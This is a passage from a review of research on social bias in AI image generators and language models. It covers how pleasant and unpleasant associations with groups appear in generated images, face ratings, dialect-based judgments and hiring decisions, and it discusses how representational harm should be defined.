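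The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant, yet 79.5% of surprised faces were male, a larger share than for sadness or fear. The models may be responding partly to how intense an emotion is. "Happy" was also the only clearly pleasant emotion in the study, so the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant depends on that one word. Adding a calm pleasant word, such as "contented", and an intense one, such as "ecstatic", would help to separate the effects of pleasantness and intensity.

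The attractiveness figures are harder to interpret. A grimace makes most people less attractive, so the high figure for disgust may reflect the expression more than the sort of person the model drew. The attractiveness classifier was also wrong more than twice as often for women as for men. The gender and race classifiers were much more accurate, including on emotional faces, so the changes in the gender and race of the people shown are more reliable.

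Because the Western and Chinese models behaved similarly, Wei and colleagues think training data is the main cause. If so, overcorrection may explain less of the result in *Draw an Ugly Person* than it first seems to. The comparison isn't conclusive, since some of the eight models may also have had training or filters intended to balance the people they draw. Wei and colleagues also tested no closed models, such as the four Kwon and colleagues used.

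Neither study shows how a model would portray a White man if the prompt asked for one. In a fixed collection of photographs, if White men were twice as common among angry people as among people in general, anger would also be twice as common among White men as among people in general. This doesn't have to hold for a generator, because each prompt produces a new set of pictures. It could draw angry people as White men and still draw a friendly, smiling man whenever a user asked only for a White man.

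### Unpleasant events and jokes

Unpleasant words had less effect when they described an event. In *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2025) had ChatGPT-4o write short scenes about pastors, rappers, judges and poets without mentioning their race or gender. Half of the scenes were neutral and half were slightly negative. The image generator DALL-E 3 then illustrated the scenes, producing ten images for each combination of occupation and tone.

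| Occupation | Non-White main characters, neutral scenes | Non-White main characters, negative scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Pastor | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Rapper | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Judge | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Poet | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The difference for rappers could easily be due to chance. The pastors and judges were also all men, and the generator's default for them was so strong that the tone of the scene could hardly have made a difference. Women and non-White people appeared mainly in the background.

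The scenes also test sentiment more than valence toward the person. In one, a poet's microphone fails during a festival performance. This is unpleasant for the poet but does not make the poet a bad person, so even a model with a strong valence bias might not change the poet's race. "Cruel" and "dishonest" are much closer to judgments of character.

An earlier text-only pilot with GPT-3.5 had more striking results. Five of the ten pastors in its negative stories were Black, compared with none of the ten in its positive stories. When Ferreira repeated the exercise with ChatGPT-4o, two of the ten pastors in each set were Black. Ferreira thinks the newer model was assigning race and gender almost at random. But ChatGPT-4o drew only White male pastors when it illustrated longer scenes, so the balance in its text did not carry over to its pictures.

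A request for humor can also produce an unpleasant portrayal. Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni began their study, which PsyPost describes, after noticing that ChatGPT had made a picture of a White man driving a car "funnier" by turning him into an obese man with oversized glasses. Two research assistants who did not know the hypothesis had ChatGPT create pictures from 150 descriptions of human activities, then asked it to make each picture funnier. They repeated the process, producing 600 images in all.

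Older people, heavier people and people with impaired vision became more common in the funnier versions, often as caricatures, while women and racial minorities became less common. The changes seemed to come mostly from DALL-E, not from the descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for it. Saumure told PsyPost that companies may overcorrect for biases about race and gender while neglecting groups that attract less political attention.

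This result shows in images the difference between sentiment and regard. A picture of a frail old man peering through enormous glasses has a light-hearted tone, but it invites viewers to laugh at him. The fall in depictions of women and minorities is less clearly a sign of favouritism toward them. Leaving them out spares them ridicule, but women were already largely absent, appearing in only about 10% of the original images.

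### Expression, posture and setting

*Visualizing gamer identity through text-to-image AI* distinguishes representational bias, which concerns who is included, from presentation bias, which concerns how they are shown. A generator could draw equal numbers of two groups and still make one look miserable, which a count of who appears would not detect.

Facial expression is the most direct sign of valence in a portrait, but a pleasant expression can have unwelcome implications. Ferreira cites a 2024 study in which Mi Zhou and colleagues examined pictures of people at work from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. The generators made women look younger and happier, and men older and more neutral or angry. A valence score would favour the women, but people associate smiling with service jobs and sterner expressions with power, so the pictures could suggest that the men are in charge.

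Posture and position can have a similar effect. Ferreira also describes work by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, who asked DALL-E 2 for a disabled woman leading a meeting. It drew a woman in a wheelchair watching someone else lead. The picture need not be unpleasant, and it would pass a test that counted disabled people.

A picture's setting can be pleasant or unpleasant even when nobody is in it. Bianchi and colleagues found that prompts containing the word "African" often produced poorer people and more dilapidated objects and surroundings. The Text-to-Image Association Test might miss this bias if the surroundings stayed dilapidated in the pleasant versions too. A test with shared comparison pictures would be more likely to detect it, but only if its prompts did not specify the background. Sun and colleagues specified a grey background, which made their results easier to interpret but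 excluded one of the main ways a video can portray a group badly.

A picture of depression can be sad without being hostile to people who have it. *Comparing Images of Depression in Mass Media and AI-Generated Pictures* accounts for this by using published images as a baseline. Both kinds of image reproduced stereotypes, but respondents found the AI-generated ones more stereotypical and more likely to suggest that people with depression are excluded from society. They found the media images more realistic and appropriate. Both sets depict depression, so the sadness of the subject can't explain why respondents viewed the generated images more negatively.

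Many of the generators in these studies are now several versions out of date. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) covers newer ones, including FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It prompts each with phrases such as "a helpful person" and "a successful person", based on 56 items from a psychological theory of values, and measures how varied the scenes are. The items are all things that people value, so the prompts lack the unpleasant terms that a test of valence needs. Adding opposites such as "a selfish person", along with a plain "person", would make this a larger version of *Draw an Ugly Person*, with the baseline that study lacks.

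### Models' ratings of faces

Many chatbots can now read pictures as well as text, so researchers can ask them to judge faces, as psychologists have long asked people to do. In 2008 Oosterhof and Todorov found that people's ratings of faces on many traits mostly reflect two dimensions, valence (whether the person looks trustworthy) and dominance (whether they look powerful). These resemble the first two dimensions that Osgood found in the meaning of words.

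In *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI*, Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow (2025) had three models rate photographs of 60 men and 60 women on 13 traits, on a seven-point scale. They then looked for the dimensions underlying each model's ratings. The table shows how strongly two of the traits were related to each dimension, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

| Rater | Trustworthy, first dimension | Dominant, first dimension | Trustworthy, second dimension | Dominant, second dimension |
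|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2008 study) | 0.94 | −0.24 | −0.06 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.22 | −0.18 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.39 | −0.34 | 0.85 |

Each model's first dimension was mainly valence and its second mainly dominance, as in people. Gürkan and colleagues also compared the models with people in 11 regions of the world, and reported almost perfect agreement on valence in every region but much weaker agreement on dominance. These regional figures need checking because those for Claude and Gemini are identical to two decimal places in every region, which is very unlikely if the two models gave different ratings.

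Models' judgments of particular faces also tend to match people's. PsyPost's *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* describes a test with 360 pairs of faces. In each pair, people had rated one face very high and the other very low on attractiveness, dominance or trustworthiness. ChatGPT's judgments matched the human ratings more than 85% of the time. Pairs with such large differences are the easiest to judge, so agreement on ordinary faces would probably be lower.

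A model whose ratings agree with people's may still be unfair, since people's impressions of faces are often wrong and may be prejudiced. Gürkan and colleagues did not compare the models' ratings across races or between men and women, although the ratings would allow it.

*Beauty and the Bias* (2025) found that, on average across the models it tested, judgments of faces differed by a statistically significant amount between genders in 76% of scenarios, between age groups in 69% and between races in 62%. These percentages measure how often the models treated groups differently, but not which groups they favoured or how large the differences were, since even a tiny difference is statistically significant with enough faces.

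Photographs of different people also vary in expression, lighting and clothing, any of which could affect a rating. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) controls for this by editing the face in a single photograph to produce matched versions. In one question, which is close to a pure test of valence, the model must imagine needing directions in the street and choose which of two versions of a person it would feel more comfortable approaching.

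However, the prompt tells the model to approximate how people might judge others, even if those judgments reflect stereotypes. A model that avoids the Black version of a face may therefore just be reporting other people's prejudice, as when chatbots list the traits that most Americans associate with a group. Asking the question with and without that instruction would show how much of the bias depends on it, though some models might refuse to answer without it.

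## Whether pleasant and unpleasant associations change what models decide

A model may link a group with unpleasant words and still treat its members fairly when it ranks job applicants or marks essays. In people, implicit associations predict behaviour only weakly. The best evidence that the association causes harm would come from a model that treats the group worse, then treats it better once researchers weaken the association. Most studies show only that associations and unequal treatment occur in the same models.

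### The same message in two dialects

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested how models react to African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. They did not mention race to the models. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

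Instead of recordings, the researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded how probable the model made various adjectives as the next word. The score for an adjective x is

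q(x) = average of log [P(x after the African American version) / P(x after the standard version)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.003 after one tweet and 0.002 after its translation into the standard dialect, the ratio is 1.5 and the score is its natural logarithm, about 0.41. Equal probabilities give a score of 0, and a negative score means the adjective is more probable after the standard version. The researchers also compared tweets that were not translations of each other and found similar results overall. These tweets differed in topic as well as dialect, as two job applicants' posts would.

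The adjectives came from the list that Katz and Braly gave to Princeton students in 1933, which other psychologists reused in 1951, 1969 and 2012. People had rated how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2. "Cruel" has a rating of −1.81 and "brilliant" one of 1.86. For each model, Hofmann and colleagues averaged the ratings of the five adjectives with the highest scores, giving more weight to those with stronger associations:

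F = sum of (rating × score) / sum of scores

They did the same for people, using the percentage who chose each adjective as its score. They also ran a version of the test that named Black and White people directly. The table shows the top five adjectives.

| Source | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|
| People asked about African Americans, 1933 | Lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People asked about African Americans, 2012 | Loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
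| GPT-2, race named | Dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| GPT-2, dialect only | Dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4, race named | Passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, dialect only | Suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The study covered 12 versions of five models, including RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-3.5. All five models associated the dialect with less favourable adjectives than people had chosen in any of the four earlier studies, including the one from 1933.

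The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the students described a group they knew by reputation, while the models described the writer of a tweet, and few tweets would lead anyone to call their writer religious. The comparison between the two dialects is sounder. Hofmann and colleagues also tested texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that neither a general bias against nonstandard dialects nor a bias against errors adequately explained the results. Single features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", were also enough to produce the associations.

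These associations seem to combine a stereotype with general unpleasantness. The models' lists include "lazy" and "ignorant" from the old stereotype of Black people, but not "musical" and "religious", which are also part of it. Wittenbrink and colleagues found something similar in students, who responded faster after the word "black" only to traits that were both stereotypic and unpleasant. The favourability score measures the valence of traits, so it cannot separate the stereotype from the general unpleasantness.

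### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

Hofmann and colleagues then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average score was −0.046, so a typical job was about 4.5% less probable after African American English, if the scores use natural logarithms. The jobs most associated with the dialect included cook, soldier and guard, and the least associated included psychologist, professor and economist.

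For the 65 jobs that Americans had rated for prestige on a scale from 1 to 9, the scores explained 19% of the variation in prestige. The slope was −7.8, but the scores varied little, so a job whose score was one standard deviation (0.053) higher had about 0.4 points less prestige on average.

The models also associated the dialect with the jobs of singer, musician and comedian. Unpleasant associations alone would not explain this, because these jobs are fairly pleasant. They fit the stereotype of Black people as entertainers. The pleasant side of that stereotype appears in the jobs but not in the adjectives, so the choice of jobs probably reflects more than valence.

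In two further experiments, the models judged imaginary defendants. The only evidence was a tweet that had nothing to do with any crime, presented as the defendant's statement.

| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict rather than acquit | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death rather than life for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The dialect raised convictions by about 11% and death sentences by about 21% relative to the standard version. Every model that could do the conviction task showed the difference, and every model except T5 showed it for death sentences. The researchers compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", adjusted for the model's general preference for either word, and counted the higher one as the model's decision. The percentages therefore do not show how often a model would convict people in normal use.

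The experiment excluded all other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect. It therefore doesn't show whether evidence such as a fingerprint or an alibi would outweigh a small bias of this kind, or whether the bias would decide cases in which the evidence was evenly balanced.

The experiment by Hofmann and colleagues also does not show that unpleasant associations caused the verdicts. Dialect changed both the adjectives and the verdicts, but it could have affected each separately. Hofmann and colleagues note that African Americans are about 12% of American adults but 33% of prisoners and more than 41% of people on death row. A model could learn from news reports that people who use the dialect are often convicted, and repeat that pattern without any general association between the dialect and unpleasantness. This would still be discrimination, but removing the unpleasant association would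 not stop it. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the tweets that produced the most unpleasant adjectives also produced the most convictions, after accounting for how strongly each tweet suggested crime.

### What human feedback changed

GPT-2's adjectives were unpleasant whether the prompt named race or only used dialect, while GPT-4's were unpleasant only for dialect. To test whether training on human feedback explains this difference, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which lacked this training, with GPT-3.5, which had it. The table shows how favourable the top five adjectives were.

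| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race named | −0.221 | 1.047 |
| Dialect only | −1.146 | −1.029 |

(The journal prints the first figure without its minus sign. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), has −0.221, which fits the reported test statistic.)

Favourability rose greatly when the prompt named race, but the change for dialect was small and could easily be due to chance. Larger models also showed weaker stereotypes than smaller ones when the prompt named race, but stronger ones when it only used dialect, even though they processed the dialect better. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers know about open racism and train it away, while common sets of training examples include nothing that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

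GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in ways other than human feedback, so the comparison does not fully isolate its effect. The models are also old, and developers have had time to respond to the findings. But the result shows that a test that names a group can miss bias that appears when a prompt only hints at the group, and job applicants' writing contains many such hints.

### Sorting words and assigning tasks

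In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with GPT-4, which seemed fair on two tests. It correctly declined to guess on 98% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. On a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions, it answered yes 90.8% of the time when the person was Black and 89.2% when the person was White.

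The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other chatbots a test modelled on the IAT. The prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. If A stands for the words that stereotypically go with girls and B for those that go with boys, then

bias = (A words labelled "girl" / all words labelled "girl") + (B words labelled "boy" / all words labelled "boy") − 1

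In one of GPT-4's answers about school subjects, five of the seven words labelled "girl" were arts and humanities, and five of the seven labelled "boy" were sciences or mathematics. This gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A score of 0 means no association, 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype and −1 means its exact reverse. On a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, GPT-4 labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", for a score of 1.

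To see whether models act on such associations, Bai and colleagues wrote a decision task to match each test. In one, the model invents short profiles of a Black and a White preschooler entering a drawing competition and suggests which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". In another, it recommends one candidate for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. The score is the share of decisions that give the worse or more stereotypical option to the marginalised group, so 50% is unbiased.

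The 21 pairs of tests covered race, gender, religion and health, with several wordings of each. On average, between 62% and 65% of decisions went against the marginalised group, depending on the wording. These decisions vary in importance. Giving a child an unpleasant word to draw does little damage by itself, while steering applicants away from executive jobs would be allocative harm.

GPT-4 was less biased when it answered yes or no about one person than when it chose between two. It approved favourable assignments about equally often for marginalised people and others, but it approved unfavourable ones more often for marginalised people. A chatbot may therefore seem fair when it scores applicants one at a time but still favour one group when it has to choose between two people.

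### Which of the tests measure valence

Only some of the 21 tests measure valence. The others measure associations with roles or traits, such as the association of women with home. The earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), gives results for each test. The table shows averages across models for one wording.

| Groups and words | What it measures | Association | Decisions against the group |
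|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", good and bad words | Valence | 0.71 | 63.5% |
| Dark and light skin, good and bad words | Valence | 0.78 | 53.9% |
| Black and White people's names, good and bad words | Valence | −0.03 | 72.2% |
| Asian and White people's names, good and bad words | Valence | −0.03 | 78.3% |
| "Black" and "white", weapons | Stereotype | 0.49 | 53.1% |
| Women and men, home and career | Stereotype | 0.36 | 74.4% |
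| Women and men, humanities and science | Stereotype | 0.30 | 66.7% |

The models strongly linked the word "black" with unpleasantness but showed no such bias against names common among Black people. "Black" and "white" are also colours with their own connotations, as in "black mood" and "white lie", so much of the 0.71 score may reflect those connotations rather than associations with people.

The decisions show nearly the opposite pattern. The models had no measurable association between Black or Asian names and unpleasant words, yet they usually recommended people with those names for the lower-status job. GPT-4 had an almost perfect association between dark skin and unpleasant words, but only 46% of its decisions about skin tone went against the darker-skinned person. Its association for Black names was almost exactly zero, yet 84% of its decisions involving those names went against the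 Black candidate.

Across all 21 tests, the correlation between the average association and the average decision is about −0.1. Leaving out the four tests with ethnic names raises it to about 0.3. Both figures are rough because those averages leave out models that refused some of the decisions. Still, they give little support to the idea that the strongest associations lead to the most biased decisions.

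One explanation is that hiring decisions depend on associations with status rather than valence. The name tests measured valence, but the decision was about who suits a high-status job, and a model can link a group with low status without linking it with unpleasantness. If so, a stereotype affected these decisions and valence did not.

The name tests may also be too unreliable to detect dislike. In a pilot a few months earlier, GPT-4 scored 0.56 for Arab and Muslim names and 0.89 for Hispanic names. In the later run, it scored −1 and 0. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, but scores that change this much are weak evidence of any stable attitude.

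### How well one answer predicts the other

Bai and colleagues report a closer link when they examine individual answers from GPT-4. They predicted each decision from the accompanying association score using logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The coefficient was 0.986, so raising the association score from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of a discriminatory decision by e^0.986, or 2.68. This is a change in the odds, although the paper describes it as a change in the chance of such a decision. If GPT-4 discriminated half the time at a score of 0, the odds would rise from 1 to 2.68, and it would discriminate about 73% of the time at a score of 1.

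This link may partly come from how the researchers measured it. They put both tasks in a single prompt because a model, unlike a sample of people, has no individuals whose two answers can be paired. GPT-4 had therefore already written its word pairs when it made the decision. Language models tend to stay consistent with earlier text, so a model that has just written "Julia – wedding" may be more likely to have Julia lead the workshop on weddings. Giving the model word pairs from another run before it decides would show how much of the link comes from this consistency.

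The tasks are also very similar, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Sorting "painful" under "black" is almost the same act as asking a Black child to draw "painful". The researchers respond that association tests should therefore be designed around the decisions that matter, which is sensible. But because the tasks are so similar, we can't learn much from the result about whether a general dislike would affect decisions with different content.

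The prompt-based test predicted GPT-4's decisions better than embeddings did. This comparison favours the prompt-based test because GPT-4's own embeddings are not public, so the researchers had to use embeddings from other OpenAI models.

### Models with further training

The problem is harder for embedding tests, because developers often adapt a model to a task by training it further on examples of that task, and this fine-tuning can change which of the model's associations matter. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), compared WEAT scores with bias in finished systems for several tasks and languages. They measured whether a system was equally likely to recognise a correct case for each group and whether its positive answers were equally reliable across groups. WEAT scores and system bias rose together only in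 very restricted settings. Often they were unrelated, or the systems with worse WEAT scores were fairer.

One possible reason is that the tests measured different things. A WEAT that pairs men and women with science and art has no obvious connection to how a system handles "nurse" and "mechanic". *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) re-examined the problem using words taken from the tasks. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference resolution, which means working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. A biased system might assume that "she" is the nurse and "he" is the mechanic. For hate speech detection, there was still little or no correlation.

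The matched tests worked for coreference, which tests stereotypes of men's and women's jobs, but failed for hate speech detection, where valence might seem more relevant. A system that links a group's name with hostility might wrongly flag harmless posts that mention the group. Even for coreference, a WEAT score of 0 did not mean the system was fair, because accuracy still differed by about 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between sentences that fitted the stereotypes and sentences that did not.

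*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that matching datasets matters. It examined a measure of intrinsic bias that correlated strongly with bias in a task when both used the same dataset. When it recalculated the measure on a different dataset, the correlation disappeared, and the measure explained only 2.5% of the differences in task bias.

The answer also depends on how bias is measured. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models to guess people's occupations from their biographies. Bias in this task correlated strongly with a version of the WEAT, and less strongly with a popular test based on pairs of stereotypical and less stereotypical sentences. With only five models, adding a few more could change either correlation a good deal.

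### Finding pictures and words

The strongest correlations come from models that do a task without fine-tuning. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval, in which a model finds the texts that best match a picture or the pictures that best match a text. The study tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, on six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women.

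In one experiment, researchers took 1,000 face pictures for each group, some of them blends of several photographs. They calculated each picture's SC-EAT score from its similarity to the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant words in an earlier version of Mohammad's list. Then they had the model retrieve the 500 best matches for each picture from about 20,000 words, each placed in a short sentence such as "This is the word happy". They averaged the valence ratings of the words retrieved for each picture and correlated these averages with the SC-EAT scores.

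They ran eight experiments of this kind, including baselines that involved no link between groups and valence.

| What the experiment tested | From picture to text | From text to picture |
|---|---|---|
| Valence of pictures and words unrelated to the groups (baseline) | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Recognition of groups (baseline) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Valence of what the model retrieved for each group | 0.81 | 0.78 |
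| Groups retrieved for pleasant and unpleasant items | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The average correlation was 0.83 over 114 analyses, of which 42 were baselines. Both measures use the same similarities between pictures and words, so this correlation is not a decisive answer to the studies of fine-tuned models. SC-EAT compares a picture's similarity to pleasant words with its similarity to unpleasant words, and retrieval ranks words by their similarity to the picture. Suppose a picture has similarities of 0.27 to "joyful", 0.26 to "kind", 0.22 to "cruel" and 0.21 to "filthy". The pleasant words are closer on average, so the SC-EAT score is positive, and a search for the two closest words returns "joyful" and "kind". If the pleasant and unpleasant similarities were swapped, the score would be negative and the search would return "cruel" and "filthy".

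Some correlation is therefore almost guaranteed. In the baseline, the correlation was just as high for pictures of animals, objects and scenes, so it mostly reflects how retrieval works rather than anything particular to social groups.

Ghate and colleagues argue that if the shared embeddings made the result trivial, the correlations would be equally high for every group, and they are not. When BLIP-2 retrieved pictures for group labels, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but only 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. The researchers suggest that the model has seen too few examples of some groups to represent them consistently. These differences show that 50 test words cannot fully predict which 500 items a search will return, but the correlations could vary between groups and still result mostly from the shared embeddings.

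A more serious limit is that each correlation covers only one group. The correlation for Black women shows that pictures of Black women with lower SC-EAT scores retrieve less pleasant words than other pictures of Black women. It does not show how much of the gap between Black and White women in the embeddings carries over to the retrieved words. That gap was large, and Black women had the least pleasant associations of the six groups, while Asian women had the most pleasant.

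The result is still useful because people search for pictures with models like CLIP. If someone searches for "a trustworthy person", the same similarities that the embedding test measures decide whose face appears first, without any fine-tuning. For retrieval, the test therefore measures something very close to the model's behaviour. A fine-tuned classifier learns from its own examples which information to use, so it may ignore valence or learn a new bias that the embedding test could not have found. This difference probably explains much of the conflict between the studies.

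### Strong associations and fair scores

Most of these models are old, and few of the tasks gave the model good evidence about the person it was judging. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight more recent models and gave them plenty of such evidence. The study concerns social status, not valence, but it directly tests whether associations affect decisions. It used ten Chilean surnames common among the elite, ten common in the general population and ten rare ones.

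To measure associations, the researcher had each model divide 100 points of probability among possible universities and types of school for a person with a given surname. To measure decisions, the researcher had each model score invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate had four kinds of relevant evidence, and the researcher changed only the name. The table shows how much higher elite surnames scored than common ones.

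| Model | Association with high status (points) | Decision (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

Gemini had the strongest association but almost no difference in its decisions. For five of the eight models, the results were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. The correlation between association and decision was 0.20 across the eight models and 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

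The correlations are less informative than the decisions themselves, because nearly every effect on decisions is close to zero, which leaves almost nothing for the associations to predict. The study shows that strong associations can exist without unequal treatment, but it can't show how the two are related in models or tasks where unequal treatment does occur.

The task's design also made bias less likely. Each candidate received a separate score, and Bai and colleagues found less bias in judgments of one person than in choices between two. Most prompts told the model how to weigh the evidence, whereas Hofmann and colleagues gave their models no relevant evidence. Removing the weighting instructions made no reliable difference in the Chilean study, which suggests that the evidence mattered more than the instructions.

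However, good evidence does not always prevent bias. Abdullah X cites a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues in which applicants' names affected language models' hiring and salary recommendations even when their qualifications were identical. An and colleagues also found that names affected hiring decisions, and that the effect varied with the wording of the prompt. A name can also matter for reasons other than status. In the Chilean study, Qwen gave candidates lower scores when their surnames were visible than when they were not, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones.

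### Changing the association

Ghate and colleagues describe an experiment by Steed and colleagues (2022), who found that reducing bias in a language model before fine-tuning did little to make the finished system less discriminatory.

This may be because the system's decisions never depended on the association, or because fine-tuning restored the association, since the examples for a task can contain the same bias as the original training text. Ghate and colleagues emphasise the second explanation. Measuring the association again after fine-tuning would help decide between them. If the association was still weak and the decisions were still unfair, it could hardly be the main cause.

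Work on coreference gives more support to a causal link. The 2024 reanalysis included some embeddings whose bias researchers had deliberately modified, and systems built on more biased embeddings tended to make more biased decisions about pronouns. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, which may differ in many other ways. But this evidence concerns job stereotypes in an older kind of model, and the same approach found little or no link for hate speech.

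Changing a model's training can also make it fairer without any clear link to its intrinsic bias. Cabello and colleagues (2023), cited by Ghate and colleagues, studied models that handle both pictures and text. They found that intrinsic bias did not consistently predict bias after fine-tuning, but that additional training on gender-neutral data reduced differences in how well the models worked for different groups. The additional training may have changed something that the association tests did not measure.

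None of these experiments isolates valence. Researchers could try to isolate it in a newer model by changing the model's hidden states while it makes a decision. Removing the direction that represents race would show whether the decision depends on race, but it would remove stereotypes along with dislike. Shifting a group's representation toward pleasantness would test valence more directly. This test would need controls, because Kozlowski and Boutyline found that shifting a word along one axis of meaning also shifts it along related ones, so the model might also represent the group as more competent or less dangerous.

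The dialect experiment would be a good place to try this. Researchers could shift a model's representation of the defendant toward pleasantness, check that its association between the dialect and crime had stayed the same, and count the convictions again. If the gap in convictions between the dialects narrowed, valence would be part of the cause. If it narrowed only when they weakened the association with crime, the stereotype would be the better explanation.

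## What unpleasant portrayals do to the people who meet them

A model's judgment of a job applicant affects that applicant directly, but most of what models write and draw has no bearing on any decision. Someone might ask for a bedtime story or a picture for a slide. If the story portrays the people of a certain town with contempt, none of them loses a job or a loan because of it. Whether it harms them depends on what counts as harm and on how the story affects its readers.

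### Where the harm lies

Researchers who test models for bias have often not made clear how unpleasant portrayals affect the people who meet them. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett et al. (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that the papers' reasons for the work were often vague or inconsistent, and that their tests matched those reasons poorly. They asked researchers to say which system behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Finding unpleasant words close to "Muslim" in an embedding test does not settle most of these questions.

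One solution is to define the association itself as the harm. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023) defines representational harm as a language model's systematic association of marginalised groups with "negative perception and stereotypes". By this definition, a model does harm even if nobody uses it. The definition combines valence with stereotypes, so a high score based on it would not show which of the two a model had.

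Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, take nearly the opposite view. For them, the harm is a change in how people think and feel about a group (including a change in valence) that could leave someone worse off. They treat insults and violence as evidence of the harm rather than the harm itself. In one of their examples, a system labels a loan applicant a credit risk but still approves the loan, and the applicant may think less of himself as a result.

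Chien and Danks also argue that linking a group with something bad is not always objectionable. A model that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may be describing the economy accurately, and a government could use that information to decide whom to help. Removing the link might lead lenders to approve loans for people who lack the support to repay them.

If, as they hold, the harm consists of changed minds, a vicious story about a minority does no harm when its only reader already despises the minority or knows its members too well to believe it. Many people would still object to the story. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) criticise researchers for conflating harms with wrongs. Philosophers usually say that a harm makes someone worse off, while a wrong fails to treat someone as they are entitled to expect. A postman who secretly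 reads a stranger's letters wrongs her even if she never finds out and nothing comes of it. A company whose chatbot routinely describes a minority with contempt might wrong that minority in the same way, whatever readers come to believe. But this is an objection to the company's conduct, and gives no reason to expect anyone to treat the minority worse.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) uses terms from the philosopher J. L. Austin to separate a system's behaviour, which it treats as an act, from representational harm, which it treats as the act's effect on the world. For example, someone who tells the neighbours that the grocer waters the milk performs an act of accusation, and if the neighbours then stop shopping there, that is an effect of the act. Under this taxonomy, tests of the text and images a system generates measure acts, and researchers have to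 study readers and viewers to find harm.

Even a clear definition of harm doesn't settle what to measure. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) identified four types of representational harm in systems that label photographs and five approaches to measurement, which did not match up one to one. They also found that reducing one type of harm can conflict with reducing another. For instance, a system that stopped labelling gender would no longer call a woman a man, but pictures of women engineers would be harder to find.

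The dispute is partly about wording, since someone who thinks a contemptuous story is wrong in itself can still care whether it makes readers more hostile. Finding out whether it does requires evidence about readers.

### Pairing things with pleasant and unpleasant material

Psychologists have long studied a simple form of exposure called evaluative conditioning, in which something repeatedly appears beside pleasant or unpleasant material and people come to like it more or like it less as a result. Yang and colleagues used this method to make students think better of Planet X than of Planet L. But the students had no earlier opinion of either planet, while people who read about a real minority usually already have an opinion of it.

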